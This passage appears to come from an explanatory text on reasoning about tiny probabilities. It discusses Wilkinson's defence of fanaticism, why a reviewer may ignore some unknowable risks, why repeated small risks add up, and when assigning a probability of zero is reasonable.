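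Hayden Wilkinson goes further in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), arguing that a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome can be better than a modest benefit for certain. One argument reaches this conclusion in small steps. Saving one life for certain seems worse than a 99.9% chance of saving a thousand, which seems worse than a slightly lower chance of saving a million. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.999, about 23,000 steps lead to a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving an enormous number of lives. Anyone who rejects that final gamble must either reject one of the steps, even though each gives up very little probability for a thousand times as many lives, or deny that the steps together make the last option better than the first.

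Wilkinson's argument seems strong as a point about consistency, but it assumes that the probabilities are known. A reviewer of unprecedented risks can rarely tell 1 in a billion from 1 in a quadrillion, and at that level is often just as unsure whether a precaution would prevent a disaster or cause one. The reviewer therefore has a practical reason to ignore some tiny probabilities without accepting a general rule that they should all be ignored.

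Forecasters shouldn't round a small risk to zero when it is repeated. An airline with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash on each flight would have about 50 crashes in a million flights. A reviewer should add up the risk over every flight, system or year that the decision covers before calling it negligible.

### When to leave a zero alone

A reviewer should leave a zero alone if it follows from a definition or a checked proof and the author claims nothing more. A reviewer can also reasonably leave a zero alone if even the highest defensible probability would not change the decision. In the monitoring example, if the company had put the probability of the lightning failure at exactly zero, it would have broken Cromwell's rule, but even a million times the real probability would add only 0.1 percentage points.

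Some possibilities are no better supported by evidence than their opposites. For example, a stranger might claim that a company will cause human extinction unless it paints its servers blue. If nobody can suggest how the colour would matter, blue paint is as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, and the company can assign both possibilities a probability of zero. It should reconsider if someone proposes a mechanism that engineers could test.
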